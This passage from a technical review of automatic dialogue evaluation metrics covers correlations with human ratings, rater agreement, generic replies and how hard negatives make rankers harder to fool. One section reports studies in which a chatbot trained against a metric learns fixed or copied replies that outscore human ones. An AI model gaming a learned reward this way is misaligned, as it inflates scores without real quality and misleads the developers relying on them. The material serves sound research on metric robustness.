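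Vasselli and colleagues suspect that DialogRPT doesn't generalize well beyond Reddit. The comparison above can't confirm this, because none of the rating sets comes from Reddit. Yeh and colleagues found that metrics mostly do better on the kind of conversation they were trained on, which supports the suspicion. But Twitter is probably the closest of these sources to Reddit, and DialogRPT's correlation there was only 0.155, about the same as on GRADE-ConvAI2. DEB was also trained on Reddit, then on DailyDialog replies that included deliberately misleading ones. It was among the best metrics, so Reddit training isn't a handicap in itself, though it may not be enough.

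DialogRPT may also measure a real quality that the raters were not asked about. The *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) makes the general point that a low correlation may only mean that the metric measures a different quality from the one the raters judged. A ranker trained on upvotes could predict engaging replies well, yet its scores could still correlate poorly with ratings of coherence.

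Vasselli and colleagues' results on DailyDialog give this explanation some support, because the relevance ranker agreed with relevance ratings better than the ensemble agreed with overall ratings. On Topical-Chat, the reverse was true. The researchers matched each part of DialogRPT with the most similar rating, so a mismatch between the qualities scored and the qualities rated should have mattered much less in their study, yet no part had a τ above 0.17.

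"Overall" ratings also reflect engagingness. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) collected the FED ratings and fitted a regression to see which of eight qualities best predicted a reply's overall rating. Relevance contributed the most, at 18%, followed closely by interest, at 16%.

#### Better chatbots are harder to grade

A metric can correlate well with human ratings of weak chatbots just by spotting nonsense. This may explain DialogRPT's best result, the 0.533 on PredictiveEngage-DailyDialog. People wrote half of the 600 replies in that set, and a simple neural chatbot generated the other half. *Predictive Engagement* (2019), the paper that introduced the ratings, notes that many of the chatbot's replies were off-topic. On the 300 human replies alone, relevance scores from the metrics of the time correlated only weakly with the ratings.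 DialogRPT may likewise have done little more than separate the human replies from the chatbot's, but Yeh and colleagues don't report its results for each half.

The best evidence that stronger chatbots are harder to grade comes from another metric, USR. In its developers' test, USR correctly ranked five sources of Topical-Chat replies. In DSTC9, Mehri and colleagues used it to score replies from 33 newer systems for the same corpus, and its system-level Spearman correlation with human ratings was just 0.35. The systems' human ratings ranged only from 3.88 to 4.28 on a five-point scale, so there was much less difference to detect.

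The pattern is less clear for DialogRPT, which did badly on both the leading chatbots in FED and the simple ones in PersonaChat, Topical-Chat and DSTC6.

The human-likeness score could misjudge strong chatbots, whose replies are sometimes rated higher than people's. In the FED ratings, single replies from Google's chatbot Meena averaged 4.19 for overall impression, compared with 3.85 for replies from people. A metric that rewards replies for seeming human would tend to score the worse replies higher. This can't explain why DialogRPT's correlation was even more negative for whole conversations. People averaged 4.60 there and Meena 4.11, so rewarding human-like text should have helped.

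### How far do raters agree with each other?

No metric can match ratings perfectly if the ratings themselves are partly noise. Suppose that two raters' scores for the same replies have a correlation of r, that k raters score each reply, and that their errors are independent. The highest correlation that even an ideal metric can expect with the average rating is then

√[ kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) ]

With three raters whose scores correlate with each other at r = 0.5, the limit on a metric's correlation with their average rating is √(1.5 / 2) = 0.87. The limit is higher than 0.5 because averaging removes some of the noise, so a metric can agree with the average rating better than individual raters agree with each other.

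The relevance ranker's low score on DailyDialog, a Spearman correlation of 0.233, is mostly due to the ranker rather than to noise in the human ratings. *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation* (2021) used 700 ratings of reply quality from the same source and reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.815, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If we treat 0.815 as r, the correlation between two raters, a perfect ranker could reach about 0.90 even with one rater per reply. The relevance ratings may be somewhat less consistent than the quality ratings, but 0.233 is too far below 0.90 for that to explain most of the gap.

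Agreement also looks high in the FED data, where five crowdworkers rated each item. The correlation between one worker's rating and the mean was 0.753 for the relevance of a reply and 0.820 for overall impression. For whole conversations it was 0.809 for coherence and 0.830 overall.

These figures are too high, however, because Mehri and Eskenazi first removed outliers. They dropped the rating furthest from the mean if it was more than half a standard deviation away. But unless all five ratings are equal, the furthest is at least 0.89 standard deviations from their mean, so the rule removed a rating whenever the workers disagreed.

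The DSTC9 ratings may be much noisier. Three crowdworkers rated each conversation, and each rating's correlation with the mean was 0.57. For single replies, in the other part of the competition, it was 0.58. Mehri and colleagues call the agreement on replies strong, but that depends on whether the mean included the rating being compared, which they don't say. If it did, three unrelated ratings would still give a correlation of 1/√3, or about 0.58, because each rating makes up a third of the mean. If the mean covered only the other two raters, 0.58 would imply a correlation of about 0.50 between any two raters, which is reasonable agreement.

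Noise in the human ratings would explain why none of the metrics that Yeh and colleagues tested had a correlation above 0.15 with ratings of single DSTC9 conversations. DialogRPT's 0.069 would then not be evidence against DialogRPT. But the ratings can't be pure noise, because their averages over 200 conversations ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order as the time users spent with them.

Asking people to compare replies instead of rating them can reduce the noise. According to the NSF workshop's report, recent work had found comparisons more robust. This may have helped DialogRPT in Gao and colleagues' test, where judges only chose between two replies. Gao and colleagues don't report how often the five judges agreed, so it's unclear how close 0.792 is to the best possible accuracy.

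Human ratings of whole chatbots can be very reliable. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) describes a method that filters out careless crowdworkers and adjusts for how strictly each worker scores. Chatbot ratings from two separate rounds of data collection correlated at 0.969. The reference-free metrics FED and USR agreed only weakly with most of these ratings, and FED's correlation was sometimes negative. Because the human ratings are so repeatable, the disagreement must come almost entirely from the metrics.

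## Can generic replies earn high scores?

In the few published examples, DialogRPT's feedback rankers give low scores to everyday stock phrases such as "Me too!". But on several similar metrics, a chatbot trained to maximize the score can outscore human replies by giving the same one-sentence reply to every context. A chatbot that simply repeats the context often outscores human replies too.

### Stock phrases in ordinary use

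Gao and colleagues scored five replies to "I love NLP!", and "Me too!" came last on Width, Depth and Updown, well behind specific replies such as an offer of a textbook. The upvote ranker that Microsoft Research released gives "Me too!" a score of 0.111, lower than the 0.171 reported in the paper, but its score for the textbook offer is almost exactly the same as the paper's.

The words associated with little feedback on Reddit fit the same pattern. Gao and colleagues' low-feedback lists include "lol", "awesome" and "upvote" for all three counts, and "wow" and "nice" for two. Comments built around these words express a reaction but give other users little to answer.

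The repository's re-ranking example, in which DialoGPT answers "Can we restart 2020?", also includes several generic replies. These are seven of the ten replies shown:

| Reply | DialoGPT's probability | Upvote score |
|---|---|---|
| "I think I'll just sit here and wait for 2020" | 0.227 | 0.429 |
| "Yeah, let's just start from the beginning" | 0.249 | 0.377 |
| "Yes, we can." | 0.496 | 0.302 |
| "It's been a while since we've seen a good reboot." | 0.351 | 0.283 |
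| "I'm up for it" | 0.306 | 0.174 |
| "I'm down" | 0.463 | 0.168 |
| "I think so, yes." | 0.328 | 0.153 |

The last three replies would fit almost any suggestion, and the upvote ranker ranks them lowest. DialoGPT gave "I'm down" the second-highest probability of the ten. But the ranker puts "Yes, we can." slightly above the joke about a reboot, so it doesn't simply detect blandness.

Length may explain part of the pattern. The three lowest-scoring replies have two to four words, while the four highest-scoring of the ten have at least seven. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) found that DialogRPT's combined score had a Spearman correlation with reply length of 0.36 on DailyDialog and 0.27 on Topical-Chat. Its correlations with human ratings were only 0.03 and 0.12. On PersonaChat, it had almost no correlation with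 either. A long generic reply might therefore score higher than "Me too!" Length can't be the whole explanation, because "Can you tell me how it works?" is a word shorter than the remark that NLP is "super useful" but has a Width score 12 times as high.

All these scores come from the feedback rankers or the ensemble. The relevance ranker's only published score for a generic reply seems to be the 0.631 for "Me too!" on its model card, and no study seems to have tested it on generic replies more broadly. Gao and colleagues' comparison of human replies with DialoGPT's provides some indirect evidence. The feedback rankers scored the human reply higher in 64% to 67% of pairs, although they had never trained on machine-written text, and Gao and colleagues suggest that DialoGPT's replies may be less engaging. The relevance ranker more often scored DialoGPT's reply higher, perhaps because it does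 not penalize bland replies much, or perhaps only because DialoGPT stays closer to the topic.

### In theory, a fixed reply cannot win

An ideal relevance ranker would not give a fixed reply a higher average score than real replies. Its score for a reply r in context c is the logarithm of the density ratio ρ = p(r|c) / p(r), plus a term that depends only on the context.

Suppose a chatbot gives the same reply r in every context, and let p(c) be the probability of context c. The average density ratio of its replies is

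Σ p(c) × p(r|c) / p(r) = p(r) / p(r) = 1

because averaging p(r|c) over all contexts gives p(r). The logarithm of any positive number x is at most x − 1. Putting ρ in place of x and averaging over contexts gives

average of log ρ ≤ 1 − 1 = 0

For real replies, the average runs over the pairs of context and reply that people actually produce. The same inequality, applied to 1/ρ, gives

average of log ρ ≥ 1 − average of 1/ρ

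The average of 1/ρ is the sum of p(c) p(r|c) × p(r) / p(r|c), which simplifies to the sum of p(c) p(r) over all pairs that can occur. That sum is at most 1, so real replies have an average log ratio of at least 0. (This average is the mutual information between contexts and replies, and it is zero only if people's replies have nothing to do with the context.)

The fixed reply therefore averages 0 or less, and real replies average 0 or more. If both sets of replies answer the same contexts, the unknown level adds the same amount to both averages, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

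Suppose one context in ten is bad news. Relative to its overall likelihood, "I'm so sorry to hear that" is 9.1 times as likely in those contexts and a tenth as likely in the others. Its average ratio is 0.1 × 9.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1, as it must be. Its average log ratio is 0.1 × 2.21 + 0.9 × (−2.30) = −1.85, because the gain from the few contexts it suits is much smaller than the loss from the rest. A fixed reply gets its highest possible average log ratio, exactly 0, when it is equally likely in every context.

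The proof assumes that the test has the same mix of contexts as the training data. If every test context were bad news, the sympathetic reply would have a log ratio of 2.21 each time, which could be higher than the average for real replies.

The proof also applies to h, the ranker's output before the sigmoid. It holds for scores between 0 and 1 if the level is the same in every context, but it can fail if the level varies. Suppose the level is so low in half of the contexts that every reply there scores about 0. A fixed reply that suits only the other half then loses almost nothing in the contexts it doesn't suit, and could score higher overall.

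### Searching for a fixed reply that wins

In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to look for weaknesses in metrics. They trained the chatbot BlenderBot, using a metric's score as the reward. BlenderBot replied to a context, the metric scored the reply, and the training algorithm made high-scoring replies more likely. Each run had 7,500 updates.

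Deriu and colleagues tested six metrics on three corpora: DailyDialog, PersonaChat and Empathetic Dialogues, in which people talk about emotional experiences. For each of the 18 combinations, they did ten runs and kept the one with the highest score on test contexts. The metrics were

- MAUDE;
- USR's retrieval score, from a classifier trained to tell the true reply from a random one;
- USR's language-model score, for natural wording;
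- USR's combined score;
- the probability that BlenderBot's own language model assigns to the reply; and
- ATT, a later metric from four of DialogRPT's five makers, trained to tell human replies from machine-written ones.

BlenderBot settled on a fixed reply in 13 of the 18 combinations, though training should have improved it if the metrics were sound. In three others it became a "parrot" that copied parts of the context, sometimes changing "you" to "I". In the last two it used a "pattern", a fixed template filled with words from the context.

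Deriu and colleagues then gave each fixed reply to every test context and compared its average score with that of human replies. The fixed reply won in 12 of the 13 cases, including these:

| Metric | Corpus | Human replies | Fixed reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUDE | DailyDialog | 0.898 | 0.985 |
| MAUDE | Empathetic Dialogues | 0.942 | 0.976 |
| USR retrieval | PersonaChat | 0.927 | 0.977 |
| USR language model | PersonaChat | 0.267 | 0.852 |
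| BlenderBot's language model | PersonaChat | 0.153 | 0.250 |
| ATT | DailyDialog | 0.0006 | 0.435 |
| ATT | PersonaChat | 0.0024 | 0.813 |

Most of these replies fit hardly any contexts, so they are not generic in the way that a stock phrase like "I don't know" is. The winning reply for MAUDE on DailyDialog was "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?", which scored 0.99 after an exchange about a meeting with someone's boss. For USR retrieval on PersonaChat, the fixed reply expressed a love of music and asked what the other person listened to "as a music lover". For ATT on PersonaChat, it was a string of numbers, exclamation marks and swear words. Only the replies for BlenderBot's language model were consistently bland, such as "I'm so sorry to hear that. What happened, if you don't mind me asking?"

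The exception was MAUDE on PersonaChat, where the fixed reply averaged 0.933 and human replies averaged 0.951. But the trained chatbot gave that reply only about 70% of the time, and its own replies averaged 0.98, so the attack still worked. The patterns, which simplify the chatbot's strategy, also scored lower than human replies on USR's combined score, by 7.09 to 7.90 on DailyDialog and 7.24 to 7.61 on Empathetic Dialogues. The chatbot's own replies averaged 8.67 on Empathetic Dialogues. It failed to beat human replies only on DailyDialog with USR's combined score.

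Some of the scores for human replies look doubtful. On DailyDialog and Empathetic Dialogues, human replies and a retrieval system's replies have exactly the same average on five of the six metrics, although crowdworkers rated the two sets differently. This could be a copying error. It probably doesn't change the conclusion for MAUDE on DailyDialog, because none of the other systems scored above 0.90 there either. The PersonaChat results don't have this problem.

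A metric could agree with human raters and still be exploited. Deriu and colleagues collected human ratings of ordinary replies, and USR's retrieval score correlated with them at 0.52 to 0.61 (Spearman) on the three corpora. The training still produced replies that scored higher than human ones on all three. ATT's failure on PersonaChat is less surprising because its correlation there was −0.10.

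### Why the search beats the proof

The proof applies only to metrics that estimate the density ratio. The two language-model scores are higher for probable wording, so a stock sentence can easily score higher than real replies, which are often surprising. ATT compares human-written and machine-written text, and MAUDE's negatives include damaged copies of the real reply.

The clearest contradiction is USR's retrieval score on PersonaChat. If a classifier trains on equal numbers of real and random replies, its ideal output is ρ / (1 + ρ), where ρ is the reply's probability in the given context divided by its overall probability. For a fixed reply, ρ averages 1 across contexts. Because the curve flattens as ρ rises, the reply's ideal average score can't exceed 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, but the fixed reply averaged 0.977. A change in the mix of contexts probably doesn't explain this, because Deriu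 and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on the same corpus.

The likely cause is that a trained network approximates the ratio well only for replies like those in its training data. It handles common phrases well. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, found "I don't know" in 0.45% of the sentences in a large collection of film subtitles. If the phrase were as common on Reddit, it would appear in about 100,000 winners and 100,000 losers among the 23 million training pairs, and the network could learn that it gives little information about the context. But the combination of good wishes and a question about a car may not occur in the training data, in which case its score depends on how the network extrapolates.

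Searching for the highest-scoring reply makes this worse, because the highest score often comes from the largest error. Suppose that 1,000 fixed replies all have a true average log ratio of 0, and that the ranker's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A reply picked at random will score 0 on average, but the highest-scoring of the 1,000 will score about 3.2. Reinforcement learning searches many more replies than this, and each update moves the model towards replies that the metric overrates.

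DialogRPT was not among the metrics in the experiment. Its relevance ranker probably has the same weakness, because it also learned from random negatives and its training does not cover the strange sentences that a search can find. The size of this weakness is unknown. Among the metrics tested, the fixed replies raised MAUDE's score by less than 0.1 but raised ATT's score on PersonaChat more than 300-fold.

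This matters little to someone grading an ordinary chatbot that never trained against the ranker, because its training didn't reward it for asking everyone about their car. Picking the best of ten drafts also optimizes the score much less than 7,500 updates do. The danger is in using the score as a training reward, which Gao and colleagues suggest as future work for DialogRPT and Guo and colleagues suggest for PMIScore, their metric that estimates the density ratio directly.

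### Copying the context

The parrot strategy led Deriu and colleagues to try something even simpler, which was to return the context itself as the reply. Each cell gives the average score for copying, then for human replies:

| Metric | DailyDialog | Empathetic Dialogues | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| USR retrieval | 0.998 / 0.928 | 0.996 / 0.891 | 0.925 / 0.927 |
| USR language model | 0.811 / 0.409 | 0.885 / 0.384 | 0.794 / 0.267 |
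| USR combined | 9.43 / 7.90 | 9.62 / 7.61 | 8.93 / 7.51 |
| MAUDE | 0.921 / 0.898 | 0.935 / 0.942 | 0.898 / 0.951 |
| BlenderBot's language model | 0.233 / 0.183 | 0.358 / 0.264 | 0.223 / 0.153 |
| ATT | 0.0002 / 0.0006 | 0.054 / 0.120 | 0.0001 / 0.0024 |

Copying, which needed no training, scored higher than human replies in 12 of the 18 cases. ATT was the only metric on which copying scored lower than human replies on every corpus, but it also had the most extreme failures on fixed replies. A metric that resists copying can therefore still fail on fixed replies.

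Guo and colleagues argue that the density ratio itself should penalize copying, because a copied reply "adds zero new information". They contrast copying with rephrasing, which confirms that the listener understood. But the ratio rises with p(c|r), the probability of the context given the reply, so it measures how well a reply identifies its context, not how much it adds. A word-for-word copy of an unusual remark, as in the example of someone repeating "I love NLP!", identifies the remark almost perfectly, so it gets a high ratio unless people almost never copy.

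Even if people never copied the context in their replies, training on random replies would not teach a network to reject copies. A random reply from another conversation almost never repeats the context, so the network would rarely see a copy as the worse reply. It learns that real replies tend to share topics and words with their contexts, and a copy shares all of them. That may be why copies get 0.998 on USR's retrieval score on DailyDialog.

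PMIScore might still penalize copying because Guo and colleagues take some of its negative examples from the same conversation as the context. If a negative is an earlier turn, it is already part of the context, so the network trains on an exact copy labeled as a bad reply. They did not test PMIScore on copied replies, so it's unclear how much this helps.

### Remedies for blandness

Developers worried about generic replies long before DialogRPT. When Li and colleagues asked a chatbot trained on film subtitles "How old are you?", its most probable reply was "I don't know." The reply "Twenty-five." was much further down the list. They attribute this to choosing the reply with the highest p(r|c), which favors phrases that are common everywhere. Their alternative was to choose the reply with the highest value of

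log p(r|c) − λ log p(r)

where λ sets the penalty for being common. At λ = 0 this is the ordinary method. At λ = 1 it is the log density ratio, the same quantity that an ideal relevance ranker uses to order replies. For the three invented replies from the earlier worked example, the values are:

| Reply | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | −6.9 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Generic | −4.6 | −2.3 | 0.0 |
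| Off-topic | −16.1 | −10.4 | −4.6 |

The generic reply scores higher than the specific one at λ = 0. The order reverses once λ passes 0.25, so a moderate penalty is enough in this example.

When Li and colleagues used the formula to generate replies word by word, some were ungrammatical. The penalty on p(r) lowers the score of all fluent text, not just clichés. In theory, as long as λ is below 1, p(r|c) should lower the score of an ungrammatical reply more than the penalty raises it, but some ungrammatical replies were still generated. The search for the highest ratio had found replies whose probabilities the models estimated wrongly, which is a milder form of what happened with the fixed replies. Li and colleagues reduced the problem by applying the penalty only to the first few words of a reply.

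Their other solution was to generate a long list of candidates by the ordinary method, then re-rank it using

(1 − λ) log p(r|c) + λ log p(c|r)

Bayes' rule makes this equivalent to the first formula, apart from a term that is the same for every reply to a given context. The candidates are mostly grammatical because the ordinary method produced them. But re-ranking can't help if every candidate is dull, so the list has to be long and varied.

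On Twitter conversations, re-ranking raised BLEU from 4.31 to 5.22 on a scale of 100. It also raised the number of distinct two-word sequences, divided by the total number of words generated, from 0.107 to 0.270. On film dialogue, generating with the penalty scored 1.74 BLEU, compared with 1.44 for re-ranking and 1.28 for the ordinary method. The gain in variety is more convincing than the gains in BLEU, because BLEU is a poor guide to chat quality and the Twitter test data was chosen partly for interestingness, which puts dull replies at a disadvantage.

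In *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*, Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018) applied the idea during training instead of re-ranking. They trained the chatbot to maximize a lower bound on the mutual information between a message and its reply. But none of these methods solves the problem of copying, because p(c|r) is high for any reply that makes the context easy to guess, and a copy of the context makes it easiest.

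Blandness may also be partly due to poor tuning of the chatbot. In *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*, Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020) counted how often a chatbot assigned a higher probability to "I don't know." than to the true reply, after adjusting for length. Their baseline model did this for 71.5% of its own DailyDialog training examples. Better training settings, including a smaller vocabulary of word pieces, cut the figure to under 5% without any mutual-information term. Average human ratings improved much less, from 3.5 to 3.8 out of 5 for coherence and from 2.6 to 2.7 for interest.

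The same count would be an easy way to test a ranker, and would provide the missing evidence on how DialogRPT's relevance ranker treats generic replies.

#### "I don't know" as the only bad example

*Relevance in Dialogue* (Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz, 2022) presents IDK, a relevance metric trained on 3,750 human dialogues. For each dialogue, the positive example is the real reply and the negative example is always the generic reply "i don't know". BERT, a language model whose parameters stay fixed, turns each pair of context and reply into 768 numbers. Training adjusts only the weights used to sum those numbers, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights towards zero.

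The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings of relevance. The baseline is an earlier metric that fine-tunes BERT with random negatives. The last column shows the IDK model with random negatives instead of "i don't know". All three used the same film dialogues for training.

| Ratings | Baseline | IDK | IDK with random negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMOD (film dialogue) | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
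| USR-TopicalChat | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| HolisticEval-DailyDialog | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| FED, single replies | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

IDK did better than the baseline on three of the four sets. As the last column shows, most of the gain came from BERT's fixed features and the penalty on the weights. The choice of negative made a fairly small difference. HUMOD, where IDK gained most, is also easy in one respect, because half of its replies are random lines from other films.

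It is odd that one negative works at all, because a flexible enough network could get a near-perfect loss by checking whether the reply is "i don't know", without learning anything about relevance. IDK avoids this because it can only reweight features that BERT had already learned from predicting whether one sentence follows another. Without the penalty on the weights, its correlation on HUMOD dropped from 0.58 to 0.42. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz say they know of no compelling theoretical reason why a single negative should work across different kinds of conversation.

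Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz tested how well IDK agrees with human ratings but did not test it on fixed or copied replies, so its resistance to either is unknown. Its training also pushes the score of "i don't know" towards zero in every context, even though the phrase is sometimes a relevant answer, for example when someone asks a question that the other person can't answer. They noticed this problem and tried a different loss, but it did not improve the results.

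## Which training examples make a ranker harder to fool?

A ranker learns what a bad reply looks like from its negative examples. DialogRPT's relevance ranker and most competing rankers used random replies as negatives. Random replies are easy to collect, but most are far off topic and some happen to fit the context, and these are faults in training as well as in tests.

*ECoh* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2024) gives the example of a customer who asks a shop to exchange a dress that is one size too big. The randomly chosen negative example is "I'd like a book about law." A ranker can reject this reply because it has nothing to do with dresses, without learning what is wrong with "Oh, that's great to hear! I hope it fits perfectly," which is on topic but ignores the request. Mendonça and colleagues expect metrics trained on random negatives to accept the second reply.

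If the random reply to the customer had been "Okay, no problem", training would have lowered the score of a good answer. Short generic replies cause most of these errors, but leaving them out does not prevent all of them. In *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) avoided short replies when they drew random negatives, then had people check 500 of the negatives. The checkers confirmed that 95% were irrelevant, so about one in twenty may have been suitable replies.

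How much this second fault matters depends on the purpose of the score. A ranker that estimates the density ratio needs generic replies among its negatives to learn that they are common everywhere. But these negatives do harm when researchers want the score to measure whether a reply fits.

### Bad replies that share words with the context

Sai and colleagues asked annotators to write irrelevant replies that used words from the context or closely related ones. In one conversation, someone says that push-ups are "a piece of cake" and that he or she can do 30 a minute. The annotators' irrelevant replies include "Push up the window and look out for a minute" and "Would you like to eat a piece of cake before gym?" Other annotators checked the replies and removed or rewrote borderline ones. The resulting dataset, DailyDialog++, has five of these adversarial replies for each of 11,429 contexts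 and five good replies for each of 19,071.

The same team built DEB, the metric that came first on two sets of ratings in the 2021 comparison by Yeh and colleagues. The team started with BERT, trained it further on 654 million real replies from Reddit and the same number of random ones, and then trained it on DailyDialog++. In the test, each model labeled replies as relevant or irrelevant. Half of the replies were relevant, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

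| Training | Accuracy with random negatives | Accuracy with adversarial negatives |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| Plus Reddit, random negatives | 84.2% | 59.8% |
| Plus DailyDialog++, random negatives | 88.3% | 66.8% |
| Plus DailyDialog++, both kinds of negatives | 88.7% | 92.7% |

Training on Reddit improved accuracy by 11.5 points when the bad replies were random, but by less than 2 points when they were adversarial. More random negatives therefore do little to help a ranker reject adversarial replies. This suggests that DialogRPT's relevance ranker is also easy to fool, since it was trained on far less of the same kind of data.

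Adding a few adversarial replies to the training data makes a ranker much harder to fool. DEB classified 45.6% of adversarial replies as bad when it was trained with only random negatives. Sai and colleagues then added 500 adversarial replies to its training data, five for each of 100 contexts, and the figure rose to 70.9%, with only a slight loss of accuracy on good replies.

The 92.7% may overstate DEB's ability, because the same annotation procedure produced both the training and the test replies. The adversarial replies are also longer than the good ones, averaging 13.8 words against 10.1, so a classifier could use length to tell them apart. DEB's Spearman correlation with human ratings of chatbot replies was 0.52, but that score appears to come from the version trained only on random negatives, so it isn't evidence that adversarial negatives improve agreement with people.

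### Closer negatives and more good replies

Writing bad replies by hand is slow. Lan, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *PONE*, looked for hard negatives among replies that already existed. Their method draws a batch of random replies, uses BERT to turn each into a list of numbers, and measures its cosine similarity to the real reply. It then picks a negative with probability proportional to

e^(similarity / t)

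where a small t favors the closest candidates. The best values of t were between 0.05 and 0.1. At 0.1, a candidate with a similarity of 0.9 is e³, or about 20, times as likely to be picked as one with a similarity of 0.6.

For the real reply "Weather reports say it is going to rain for a week", the method picked "It may rain again later today" as a negative example, while a random draw gave "It has been conquered by many people in history." The method's pick is much harder to reject, but it would also be a reasonable answer to most questions about the weather. Compared with random negatives, negatives chosen to resemble the real reply are less often too easy to reject, but more often acceptable replies wrongly labelled as bad.

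PONE also adds good examples. A small chatbot writes five more replies to each context, and the scorer relabels them repeatedly, to weed out bad ones, until the labels stop changing. Lan and colleagues compared the parts of the method on four sets of 100 rated replies, two in English and two in Chinese. The baseline was BERT-RUBER, a version of RUBER built on BERT and trained on random negatives. These are the average Spearman correlations with the raters:

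| Training | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| BERT-RUBER | 0.37 |
| Closer negatives only | 0.43 |
| Extra good replies only | 0.48 |
| Full PONE | 0.50 |

The extra good replies helped about twice as much as the closer negatives, though the samples are small. A ranker trained on only one good reply per context may learn to accept too narrow a range of replies. *PoE* (2022) also added good replies, from DialoGPT and BlenderBot, and combined random negatives with machine-altered ones.

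In one of Lan and colleagues' examples, someone says, "Tell me a little bit about yourself please", and the chatbot gives the generic reply, "Ok, thank you very much". BERT-RUBER scored the reply 0.99 and PONE scored it 0.29, while the human ratings averaged 0.20 on the same scale.

### Negatives written by machines

Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham, in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, began with the mistakes that dialogue systems make while staying on topic. Some replies get the time wrong, for example by answering a question about next Monday with what happened yesterday. Others would suit the other speaker, as when an interviewer asks what salary a candidate expects and the candidate replies, "If you work overtime, I will pay you extra salary."

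They produced such mistakes automatically in two ways:

- Mask-and-fill blanks out parts of a relevant sentence, and a language model fills the gaps to suit a different conversation. After a question about a hotel stay, "I enjoyed a … at the …" became a sentence about enjoying a marriage.
- The keyword method has a language model answer a different conversation while using keywords from this one. For "How long did it take you to get your license?" it wrote "We will bring our license and documents."

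Either method can produce an acceptable reply by accident. To reduce that risk in mask-and-fill, the researchers blocked the original words, made related words much less likely, and dropped replies that had changed too little.

They then trained a version of BERT on each kind of negative, plus random negatives, and compared each version's scores with 1,500 human ratings of DailyDialog replies.

| Additional negatives | Spearman correlation |
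|---|---|
| More random replies | 0.313 |
| Replies found by the search formula BM25 | 0.350 |
| Mask-and-fill | 0.361 |
| Human-written, from DailyDialog++ | 0.371 |
| Good replies altered by rules, such as swapping pronouns | 0.388 |
| Keyword method, with some keywords swapped for related words | 0.401 |

Training on any of the harder negatives worked better than training on random ones, but the largest gain was only 0.09. Human-written negatives came third. Gupta and colleagues suggest that people find it difficult to imitate machines' mistakes, which is plausible because people write errors, such as a pun on "push up", that few chatbots would make.

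Mendonça and colleagues had a large language model, GPT-3.5, write one coherent and one incoherent reply to each context, with a short explanation of each. They used these to train ECoh, a family of models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters that answer yes or no when asked whether a reply is coherent. GPT-4 wrote the test replies, and language experts found more than 97% of a sample appropriate.

The results are F1 scores, which combine how many cases of a class a model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class. Always answering yes scores 0.333 here, and a coin flip would score about 0.5.

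| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on random negatives | 0.430 |
| UniEval, trained on random negatives | 0.500 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.910 |
| ECoh, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.945 |
| ECoh, 4 billion parameters | 0.975 |

The two models trained on random negatives did no better than chance. However, the figures are averages over English, German, Italian and Chinese, which puts both models at a disadvantage because they are built on language models trained mainly on English. Converting their scores to yes-or-no labels also hurt their results. UniEval's raw scores had a correlation of 0.33 with the right answers, so they contained some information that the labels lost.

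ECoh kept its lead on conversations from PersonaChat, which it had not trained on. The smallest version again scored 0.945, and 0.910 in French, a language absent from its training data. But GPT-4 wrote those bad replies too, so the test may not have included new kinds of mistakes, even though it had new topics and a new language.

Later projects have used strong language models to label replies as well as to write them. For *Soda-Eval* (2024), GPT-4 made more than 120,000 assessments of single turns in conversations written by GPT-3.5. The conversations were mostly fluent and relevant but had recurring problems with coherence and common sense, which random negatives teach a ranker very little about. Training open models on these assessments improved their agreement with GPT-4's labels. In *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso call existing benchmarks for dialogue evaluators static and outdated,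 and use several language models to generate new test conversations. *SKG-Eval* (2026) includes an ECoh-style coherence judge that prompts a language model to give a rating from 1 to 5 and ignore factual errors, so it needs no negative examples.

### Three levels of coherence

All these methods sort replies into good and bad, while people usually rate coherence on a scale. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Quantifiable Dialogue Coherence Evaluation*, trained the metric QuantiDCE on three levels of coherence. All the replies came from DailyDialog++, with random replies at level 1, adversarial replies at level 2 and good replies at level 3. This assumes that an irrelevant reply is more coherent if it shares words with the context, which is debatable.

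BERT and a small added network give each reply a score s between 0 and 1. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the average scores at the three levels for one context. The loss is the sum of three parts:

- Separation: for each pair of levels j < l, max(0, 0.3 × (l − j) − |eⱼ − eₗ|). Neighboring levels should be at least 0.3 apart, and levels 1 and 3 at least 0.6.
- Compactness: for each reply, max(0, |s − e| − 0.1), where e is the average for its level. Scores should stay within 0.1 of that average.
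- Ordering: for each pair of levels j < l, max(0, eⱼ − eₗ). Better levels should score higher.

(The paper prints the ordering difference the other way round, which would penalize the right order and must be a slip.)

Suppose the averages for levels 1, 2 and 3 are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. Levels 1 and 2 are 0.1 too close, so the separation loss is 0.1. The averages are in the right order, so the ordering loss is 0. If the averages are reversed to 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, the separation loss is still 0.1, but the ordering loss is 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 1.4.

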